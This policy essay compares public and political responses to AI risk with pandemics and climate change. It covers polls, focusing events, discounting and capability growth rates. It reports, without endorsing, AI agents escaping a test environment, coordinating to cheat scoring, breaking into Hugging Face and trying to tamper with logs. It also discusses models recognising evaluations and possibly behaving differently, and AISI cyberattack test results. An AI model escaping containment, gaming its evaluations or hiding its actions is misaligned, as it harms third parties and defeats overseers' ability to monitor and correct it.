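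The WHO declared an influenza pandemic in June 2009, and governments ordered vaccines in bulk. Laboratories confirmed only about 18,500 deaths. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused health authorities of spreading unjustified fear and wasting public money. Two years later, Fatimah Dawood and colleagues estimated that the virus had killed between 151,700 and 575,400 people in its first year.

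The toll of the 2009 flu pandemic stayed below what officials had feared, probably more because the virus was milder than expected for most people than because of prevention. In many countries, the vaccine arrived after the autumn peak. But the public can't easily tell good luck from good prevention, and voters may punish a government for either. France had ordered 94 million doses and used only a small fraction of them, which critics held against the health minister for years. The French state also had about a billion surgical masks at that time, but by early 2020 it had little more than a hundred million. Old masks had expired, and officials had shifted part of the responsibility for stockpiling to employers, but the ridicule of 2009 had also made large stockpiles hard to defend. As a result, France was short of masks when COVID-19 arrived.

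### What people can see of AI

People already see some of AI's harms in daily life, when students hand in essays they didn't write or when they read about plans for a data centre near their home. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 65 per cent of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise (Birnbaum, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*, 2026). Seventy per cent expected AI to reduce job opportunities. Fear for one's own job is less common but growing. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that 27 per cent of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

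Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or at helping someone make a biological weapon, are much harder for the public to see. Most of the evidence comes from tests, which few people read about.

Nobody has yet observed a catastrophe caused by AI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and broke into another company's systems, but that was far from a threat to survival. For the gravest risks, then, there is no observed harm to convince people, so the evidence has to come from tests.

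### Two measurements of dangerous capability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. It built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model works alone and can use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes).

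AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model was the first to complete the whole simulated attack, "The Last Ones", and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

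The simulated networks are easier targets than many real ones because the model starts with network access, no one defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems, but says it can't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The second measurement is more reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work of the kind needed to make a virus. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants tried to produce a harmless virus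 that researchers use in gene therapy. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and had to work out which methods and materials to use.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily produce. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a real effect, so after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

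Language models had already outperformed experts on written biology tests, but this did not translate into much practical help for beginners. Over the weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The trial is good evidence about mid-2025 but weak evidence about the end of 2026, because the models are now more than a year old and AISI's results show how much a capability can change in that time.

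### Why a test persuades less than a casualty

A successful simulated attack is evidence of danger, but a catastrophe would follow only if four other conditions held. Real networks must resemble the simulated one, a malicious person or a model outside human control must attempt the attack, the defenders must fail, and the damage must be severe. A reader who is 70 per cent sure of each condition, and treats them as independent, should be only about 24 per cent sure that all four hold. People would not need this reasoning to see the danger if an AI system had already shut down a hospital.

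An AI test also has no victim. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave people five dollars and asked them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about one named girl gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Giving to charity is different from supporting a law, but the result suggests why heat deaths get less attention than they deserve given how many there are. An AI test result gives people even less to respond to, since it doesn't include even a count of victims.

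Climate scientists face a similar problem when they present projections from models, but they can at least point to a century of rising temperatures and to shrinking glaciers. AI researchers have only a few years of test results, and they often have to replace the tests because AI models have become too capable for them.

Harm is even harder to see if a model can detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only until the test was over. An AI model might similarly behave well when it detects a test and differently in ordinary use, even if nobody programmed it to do so.

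In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model changes its behaviour, but it means that a model that behaves well in a test might do so because it behaves well generally or because it recognised the test.

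Evaluation awareness weakens some tests more than others. A model can't fake a skill it lacks, so AISI's finding that Mythos Preview can take over a weakly defended network stands whether or not the model knew the network was simulated. Failures are harder to interpret, because the model could have held back. Evaluation awareness most weakens tests of how a model chooses to behave. People who are worried can dismiss a good result as an act, and sceptics can dismiss a bad one by saying the model knew nothing was real. Researchers uncovered Volkswagen's deception by measuring emissions on the road, and monitoring AI systems in ordinary use would help in the same way.

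The prevention paradox is likely to affect AI as well. The closest precedent is the "millennium bug", a fault in software that stored years as two digits and might have failed on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Little went wrong, and many people decided the problem had been a hoax. They could point to countries that had prepared less and also had few problems, though some of them used software that others had already fixed. If developers find and remove dangerous AI abilities before release, the public will see nothing happen, which would make it easier to believe that the warnings were a hoax. Donald Trump has already called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

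### Wide concern, low priority

Most Americans are worried about AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026, 73 per cent said AI companies were not doing enough to prevent serious harm. Fifty-five per cent thought slowing development would be good, and 13 per cent thought it would be bad (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre in Chicago, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast. About 8 in 10 thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

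People generally worry most about risks they have seen or can easily imagine. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll reported by The Pulse of NH, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65 per cent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. A smaller group, 33 per cent, saw a high risk of human extinction, though that is still a large share for something nobody has seen. Visibility may explain part of the gap, but people may also think extinction is less likely, as many experts do.

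AI ranks much lower when pollsters ask what will decide people's votes. In an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October, shortly before the midterm elections, 35 per cent named AI among the most important issues, compared with 85 per cent for the economy, 69 per cent for health care and 64 per cent for the war in Iran, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Voters see prices every time they shop. "We can barely afford anything," a 65-year-old woman in Georgia told the Associated Press, in KSAT's *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington* (2026).

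Climate change is in a similar position. In a Gallup poll that month, 29 per cent of registered voters called it extremely important to their vote, the lowest of 11 topics, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. Data-centre construction, the most visible part of AI, got 30 per cent. By contrast, at the height of COVID-19 in April 2020, 45 per cent of Americans told Gallup, in answer to an open-ended question, that it was the country's most important problem.

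Congress, which would have to pass any American law on AI, had even less reason to feel pressure. In April, only 6 per cent of senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues. The summer's incidents may have changed their minds. Neither party is clearly identified with the issue, so worried voters have no obvious choice. In July, 51 per cent of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy.

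These polls cover only the United States and asked different questions. Together, they still clearly show that concern about AI risk is widespread but that people give it low priority. This pattern is much closer to climate change than to COVID-19.

### Benefits that people can see

AI is more like fossil fuels than a virus in that many people benefit from using it. Fossil fuels heat homes and run cars, and the people who benefit notice this every day. During the pandemic, people protested against lockdowns, which had obvious drawbacks, but nobody wanted to keep the virus itself. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 57 per cent said AI was bad for society, yet 50 per cent said it was good for them personally.

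People who find a technology useful are unlikely to support getting rid of it. In a September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. More workers expected AI to make their jobs easier than harder. Many people also hoped it would lead to medical discoveries, and thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

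Slowing the development of frontier AI would disrupt people's lives less than cutting fossil fuel emissions, which means changing the cars and boilers they already have. Today's models would remain available, so users would lose only improvements they haven't yet seen. That may be why 55 per cent of Americans welcome a slowdown even though half say AI is good for them. It also suggests that daily users would resist limits on new models less than drivers resist higher fuel taxes, although the companies and investors who expect to profit from those models can clearly see what they would lose.

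## Whether triggering events occur and what they change

A single event can make people notice a danger they don't see in daily life. On 24 March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had argued for about 14 years over who should pay for oil spills. Seventeen months after the accident, it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which raised companies' liability and required new tankers to have double hulls.

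### How an event becomes policy

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied oil spills and other disasters as "focusing events" in *After Disaster* (1997). A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or shows that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls mainly on one place or group. The public and officials learn of it at almost the same time, so the people responsible have little chance to prepare their own account.

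Events of similar size can have very different political effects. Birkland found that earthquakes led Congress to discuss how to prevent future damage, because seismologists and engineers had organised to press for prevention. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief.

John Kingdon gives a broader account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He thinks policy changes when officials recognise a problem, specialists have already worked out a solution, and the political moment is favourable, such as after a change of government or a shift in the national mood. He calls this combination a policy window, and it usually closes quickly. A disaster can open one, but he doubts that a single event does much alone. It has more effect if it confirms an existing worry or follows similar events.

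Attention also tends to fall again. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described how people discover a problem with alarm and expect to solve it soon, then realise how much a solution would require, lose interest, and turn to something newer. He expected this with problems that don't hurt most people directly, that come from arrangements that benefit many people, and that don't stay exciting for long. AI has the first two features, though it may hold people's interest better than air pollution did. Downs also noticed that agencies founded during the alarm often survive it, so a short period of attention can have lasting effects.

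### What extreme weather changes

Floods, fires and heatwaves give climate campaigners a possible focusing event every year, but the effect on opinion is small and short-lived. In *Extreme weather events and climate change concern* (2016), David Konisky, Llewelyn Hughes and Charles Kaylor matched Americans' survey answers with records of extreme weather near their homes. Recent events made people modestly more concerned about climate change, while events further in the past made no difference.

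Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger found in *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting* (2020) that voter support for costly climate measures in California rose by 5 to 6 percentage points among people living within 5 kilometres of a recent wildfire. There was almost no effect beyond 15 kilometres, or in Republican areas at any distance. Wildfires therefore seem to move people to act mainly where they already accept that the climate is changing.

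Daniel Nohrstedt and colleagues (2021) compared changes in disaster policy across 85 countries over eight years. On average, countries with more natural disasters, or deadlier ones, did not improve their policies more than other countries did. But after similar losses, some countries improved a great deal and others hardly at all.

The heatwave of August 2003 killed about 15,000 people in France, and by the next summer the government had a plan with weather alerts and checks on elderly people who live alone. Another heatwave came in July 2006. Anne Fouillet and colleagues calculated that such temperatures would previously have caused about 6,450 extra deaths, but the actual number was about 2,070. The plan probably accounts for part of the difference. It did nothing about greenhouse gas emissions, though, and a carbon tax is a much less obvious response to a heatwave than care for the elderly.

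### The WHO's formal alarm

Pandemics have a formal trigger, which climate change lacks. Under the International Health Regulations, a government that learns of a possible international health threat has 48 hours to assess it with four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

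If the answer to any two questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. A few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, always require notification. The WHO can also ask a government to verify news reports.

The WHO's director-general then consults an emergency committee of outside experts, but makes the final decision on whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern. The Regulations define this as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. After a declaration, the director-general issues recommendations on matters such as travel and testing. These recommendations lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them, and governments can ignore them.

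The WHO's emergency committee on COVID-19 first met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree. It met again on 30 January, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency that day. By then, fewer than 100 people outside China had tested positive, and none of them had died. The United States barred most foreign travellers who had recently been in China, and South Korea approved a test within days, but many countries waited to see what would happen. An independent panel that reviewed the response for the WHO later called February 2020 a lost month.

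On 11 March, Tedros described the outbreak as a pandemic. The word had no legal force, and six weeks earlier he had already used the strongest formal alarm then available. By 11 March there were more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries, and hospitals in northern Italy were overwhelmed. Italy had announced a national lockdown two days before. The United States declared a national emergency on 13 March, France went into lockdown on 17 March, and Britain followed on 23 March.

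The formal warning came while there was still time to prepare, but most governments took forceful measures only after seeing what the virus did to a rich European country. A similar warning about AI could help officials who want to act, but it would probably not persuade the others on its own.

### Panic and neglect

Health officials often speak of a cycle of panic and neglect. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the WHO and the World Bank founded after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, used the phrase in *A World at Risk*. The report came out in September 2019, about three months before the first reports of COVID-19.

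The US Congress sharply raised spending on health emergencies after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. The main federal grant for state and local health departments to prepare for emergencies then fell from $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020, before adjusting for inflation. The equivalent grant for hospitals fell from $515 million in 2004 to about $275 million.

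Money to fight an outbreak often comes late. In February 2016, President Barack Obama asked Congress for $1.9 billion to fight Zika, a virus that causes birth defects. Congress approved $1.1 billion at the end of September, after the summer mosquito season. In the meantime, the administration had moved more than $500 million to Zika, mostly from what remained of the Ebola budget, which left less money for Ebola preparation.

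COVID-19 did not clearly end the cycle. In 2022, the WHO and the World Bank estimated that pandemic preparedness needed about $10.5 billion more a year in international funding. A new Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, raised about $2 billion in its first two years.

South Korea did better after a much smaller outbreak. In 2015, a traveller brought home MERS, a respiratory disease related to SARS. It infected 186 people in the country and killed 38. Heavy criticism followed, directed at failures that a law could fix, such as slow testing and secrecy about which hospitals had cases. The government then strengthened its disease control agency and changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests in an emergency before full approval. These changes allowed South Korea to test for COVID-19 on a large scale in February 2020.

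### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own using software tools. OpenAI had reduced their usual refusals for the test and tried to isolate them from the internet.

The AI agents got out of their test environment. *Brief independent investigation* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that from 7 to 13 July about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company through which developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's statement *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), the agents reached Hugging Face's production database to get test solutions. They also used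 four accounts on other online services.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The public did not yet know whose agent it was. OpenAI learned almost by accident that the agent was its own. After an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July.

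Many details came out weeks later. OpenAI first described the message board at a security conference on 5 August. On 26 August it released a 37-page technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In July, OpenAI had said the agents were intent on finding the solutions, but the outside researchers found that the agents had worked out a universal cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it. The attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of that effort.

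The reports also showed that OpenAI could have acted sooner. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists failures to notice or act on signs that models were breaking out of their test environments.

Yet OpenAI had asked the outside researchers to examine only the week of 7 to 13 July, which left out most of the period in which it could have prevented the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except what they point out. A reader commenting on the report on the forum LessWrong wanted investigators to have the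 access and editorial independence that American plane crash investigators have, and a law to require it if companies refuse. METR has since asked for independently led or reviewed investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily paused some of their work, and could end the pauses without anyone's permission. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, an Axios article, reported that OpenAI said on 18 August it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after another agent got around internet restrictions, the company announced a wider pause on its most capable models, according to the Press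 Trust of India. Reuters reported that it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic said in August that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

Official investigations came more slowly. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. At the end of the month, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. If so, the attack did not cause it.

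Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, and disclosed a fourth incident in September. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. According to The Indian Express, Australia's prime minister said an OpenAI agent had entered a government website in June. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Kingdon would expect these incidents to have more effect together than any one of them would alone.

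The attack fits most of Birkland's definition, since it was sudden and pointed to greater harm than it caused. However, the public learned of it in stages over six weeks, most of the details came from the company responsible, and there were no images of damage comparable to those of an oil spill.

### The warning-shot debate

People who work on AI safety use "warning shot" for an incident serious enough to alarm people but limited enough to leave time to act. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) applies the term to the Hugging Face attack. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and said it "might be the last one we get". A more capable group of agents might, for instance, hide what it had done, and the agents in July had already tried to tamper with logs.

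Some people expect a limited disaster to bring action, and there are good historical examples. Thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly in Europe, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children around 1960. The United States had very few cases because an American official, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve it. Even so, newspaper stories about her in July 1962 revived a drug regulation bill that had been losing support in the Senate. Congress passed it unanimously that autumn, and companies have since had to prove that a new drug works before selling it.

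Others doubt that any AI incident will be clear enough. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, cites an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Of those who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works because it lets everyone know that leaving is acceptable. He expects no event to do this for advanced AI, because people will always be able to interpret any event differently.

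An organisation can also get used to warnings. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986, engineers had seen damage to the rocket seals on earlier flights. Because those shuttles came back, the engineers gradually came to accept the damage, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance. The signs that OpenAI missed before July look similar. In its July statement, the company said it expected such incidents "to become more commonplace".

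The reactions to the Hugging Face attack support the sceptics in one respect: people drew the conclusions they already favoured. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the attack proved the need for open AI development, a view he had long held. In September he told the UN Security Council that the more important part was that his company had defended itself with AI. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) sets out plans for more secure research systems, closer monitoring of models' reasoning, changes to training and a central team for incidents. It also describes how the safeguards in OpenAI's public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. Like the French heat plan, these measures address a real cause of the event that prompted them, but they don't address how fast companies build more capable models.

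### Opinion, searches and news from July to November

If the attack had been a strong warning shot, poll results should have changed after July. Few good comparisons are possible because pollsters ask different questions. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) and Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) give figures from the weeks before the attack. The table compares them with later polls.

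| Opinion among Americans | Before the attack | After the attack | Same pollster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 71% (YouGov, May) | 64% (AP-NORC, October) | No |
| AI could cause human extinction | 27% think it likely (The Argument, May–June) | 33% see a high risk (Ipsos, October) | No |
| Against an AI data centre in their community | 65% (Quinnipiac, March) | 72% (Quinnipiac, September) | Yes |

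The wording differs in the first two rows, so they can't show a trend, though a dramatic change in opinion would probably still be visible. The seven-point rise in the third row is larger than chance would normally produce. But the opposition is mostly about bills and local nuisance, so it is weak evidence of fear of agents that escape.

The Straits Times reports a closer comparison from Reuters/Ipsos, in which the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, the highest since the pollster began asking in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, so a three-point change could easily be chance, and the August poll was also taken after the attack.

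Americans were uneasy about AI well before July. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five high-quality surveys. In June, 52 per cent told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. In 2021, the ratio of concerned to excited had been about two to one. In a spring survey, harm to politics from AI ranked third among Americans' fears, behind corrupt officials and another world war, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026).

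YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern about this outcome rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 per cent. If this continues, new incidents may mainly affect opinion on one side, as wildfires did in California, making broad support harder to win.

There is even less data to compare outside the United States. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of respondents to a Russian online poll in early November thought fears of losing control of AI were justified. Older Russians were the most worried, whereas Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports more concern among Americans under 30 than among those over 60. There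 is no earlier Russian figure to show whether the summer's incidents affected opinion.

Searches and news coverage suggest that the trigger was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused the industry of gambling with people's lives, rather than the attack. Google searches for "will AI kill us all?" rose by more than 5,000 per cent in September compared with August, according to Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?*. Such a large percentage can come from a very low starting point, but the surge followed Coxon's resignation, whereas the attack took place in July and was reported in August.

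Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* describes that week in September. Parents at a hockey game asked Congressman Josh Gottheimer what was going on, and a pastor in Miami got questions about AI at Bible study. Nate Soares, who has warned of extinction for years, said his message had "never broke containment until now". An executive at a security company said the Hugging Face hack and Anthropic's warnings had together changed how his customers thought. The hack may have made Coxon easier to believe, but he might have had the same effect without it, and the available data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

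By September, two of Kingdon's three conditions were in place. Many people saw a problem, and Gottheimer and others had introduced bills. The third condition, the political moment, was much less favourable. In October, 67 per cent of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but he still wanted fast development, and the House of Representatives was in recess until November.

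## How far off the harm is and how fast it grows

An unchecked outbreak can grow a thousandfold during a few weeks of congressional recess, a delay that makes almost no difference to the climate. People often call climate change a creeping threat and a pandemic an acute one, but these labels combine three separate questions: how soon serious harm will occur, how fast the danger grows, and whether people can reverse the harm afterwards.

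How far off a harm is, how fast it grows and how long its damage lasts can vary separately. An asteroid due to hit Earth in 50 years would be a distant danger that doesn't grow, but its damage could be permanent. A flood can arrive overnight, but the town it hits may be back to normal within a year or two.

Most of COVID-19's effects on society faded, though the deaths were permanent and some people remained ill. Climate change is much harder to reverse, because part of the carbon dioxide people emit today will still be warming the planet in a thousand years.

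Nobody knows how far off the gravest harm from AI is, although capabilities have been growing quickly. Some kinds of harm are easier to reverse than others. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot in an afternoon, but it can't take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and loss of control is by definition hard to reverse.

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that irreversibility is a reason for caution even when the danger is uncertain. If people expect to learn more later, it is worth giving up some benefit now to keep their options open. For AI, this supports delaying steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing a dangerous model. It is a weaker argument against AI in general, since delay can also do irreversible harm, for example to patients who die before a new drug arrives.

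### What future damage is worth today

Economists compare present and future costs by discounting, which means giving a cost less weight the later it comes. If damage D occurs in t years and the yearly discount rate is r, its value today is D ÷ (1 + r)^t. Damage of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $249,000 today at a discount rate of 1.4 per cent, but only about $4,700 at 5.5 per cent.

Both rates come from the economics of climate change. Nicholas Stern used the lower one in his 2006 review for the British government, and William Nordhaus used roughly the higher one in his criticism of Stern. They used the same formula:

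r = δ + ηg

Here δ is how much less weight people get only because they live later, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η is how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. Stern's figures were 0.1 + (1 × 1.3) = 1.4 per cent, and Nordhaus's were 1.5 + (2 × 2) = 5.5 per cent. Stern called for immediate, deep emissions cuts, whereas Nordhaus preferred modest cuts that would tighten over time.

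If the same damage were only 10 years away, it would be worth about $870,000 at Stern's rate and $585,000 at Nordhaus's. The higher estimate is about 1.5 times the lower one, compared with 53 times over a century. If serious harm from AI is about a decade away, discounting gives a much weaker reason to delay action on AI than on climate change. Extinction is an exception, because most of the loss would fall on later generations. Stern included his 0.1 per cent to allow for the chance that humanity would die out, and it implies a chance of nearly 10 per cent per century.

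Politicians also have to consider elections. Beard and colleagues describe a 2022 World Economic Forum survey in which leaders named social problems among their main worries for the next five years, but environmental risks took all five top places over ten years. Leaders who see climate change as a more distant risk can leave it to their successors. On the shortest forecasts, AI would cause serious trouble while today's leaders are still in office, so they have less excuse to put it off.

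### Treating a threat as permanent

Discounting explains why governments might do little about a distant harm, but not why they might treat a threat to survival as routine. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) attribute this to how people think about time. They study the 1940s discussions on international control of atomic energy and the 1987 to 1992 debates on climate cooperation, which ended with the UN climate convention.

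A claim that something threatens humanity's survival implies that history could end. Sovereign states, on this account, depend on the assumption that history will continue indefinitely, so people who accept the claim have reason to ask whether separate states should have the final say over the threat. Policymakers who work within the system of states therefore tend to "eternalize" the danger, meaning that they interpret it as a permanent condition humanity can live with and only needs to manage, rather than an emergency that calls for action to end it.

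Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2023) see a contradiction in an earlier article on nuclear weapons. If more people believed that time could run out, the world would move towards an authority above states. If they keep assuming it can't, they underestimate the threat, which makes nuclear war more likely.

The climate convention fits their theory because it commits countries to stabilising greenhouse gases at a safe level without naming the level or a date. But the United States opposed binding targets in the talks, largely because of their cost, and other countries wanted it to join, which is a simpler explanation for the omissions.

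The response to ozone depletion is harder for the theory to explain. Scientists proposed in 1974 that chemicals used in refrigerators might be destroying the ozone layer, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 (Chin, 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*). In 1990, they set a date for rich countries to stop producing the main chemicals. Sovereign states can therefore set a date for ending a global danger, at least if affordable substitutes exist. Uchaev and Kvartalnov could reply that few people saw the ozone hole as a threat to humanity's survival, so it never challenged the system of states.

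If governments come to see AI risk as permanent, they will probably set up dialogues and regular reports without deciding what would make them stop development. The incident channel that Washington proposed in September 2026 fits this description. But a sensible government might also start this way when it doesn't yet understand a danger, so the channel is weak evidence for the theory.

### Three rates of growth

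The speed of AI progress is easier to measure than how far off the harm is. METR gives AI models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. It then estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long the tasks take people when the model succeeds at half of them. In METR (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, the horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and more than 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

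Later estimates by AISI and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. The table compares this with an outbreak that doubles every 3 days and with human-caused warming, which Piers Forster and colleagues estimated in 2025 at 0.27°C per decade. The last column is the time from the decision to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement to its adoption.

| | After 30 days | After 2 years | After 41 months |
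|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked outbreak, doubling every 3 days | About 1,000 times as many cases | It has run out of people to infect | It has run out of people to infect |
| AI time horizon, doubling every 4 months | 1.2 times as long | 64 times as long | About 1,200 times as long |
| Global warming at 0.27°C per decade | 0.002°C warmer | 0.05°C warmer | 0.09°C warmer |

The climate changes so little in 41 months that a treaty negotiated over that time would still fit the original problem. An outbreak spreads too fast for governments to negotiate a treaty after it starts. AI's pace is between the two. If negotiations began when models could do one-hour tasks, they would end when models could do tasks of about 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks. Task length would grow 19-fold even in the 17 months that Congress took to pass a law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

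These figures measure how fast a capability grows, not how fast harm grows. Each new infection is itself a harm, but a model that can work for a week may be used for harmless work such as bookkeeping. Harm from AI could also come in jumps, since an attacker who completes half the steps in AISI's simulated network has not done half the damage of a takeover.

Time horizons also grow only because companies pay for chips, researchers and training, so slowing AI requires fewer people to change their behaviour than slowing an outbreak does.

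The trend may not hold either. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons now grow about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a large share of computing budgets. Companies can quickly multiply their spending on a small item, but not on one that already takes up much of the budget.

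Small differences in the doubling time lead to very large differences in growth over 41 months. With METR's older estimate of seven months, horizons would grow about 58-fold. With the 89 days that METR calculated in January for the period since 2024, they would grow more than 16,000-fold, and negotiators could not plan for both outcomes.

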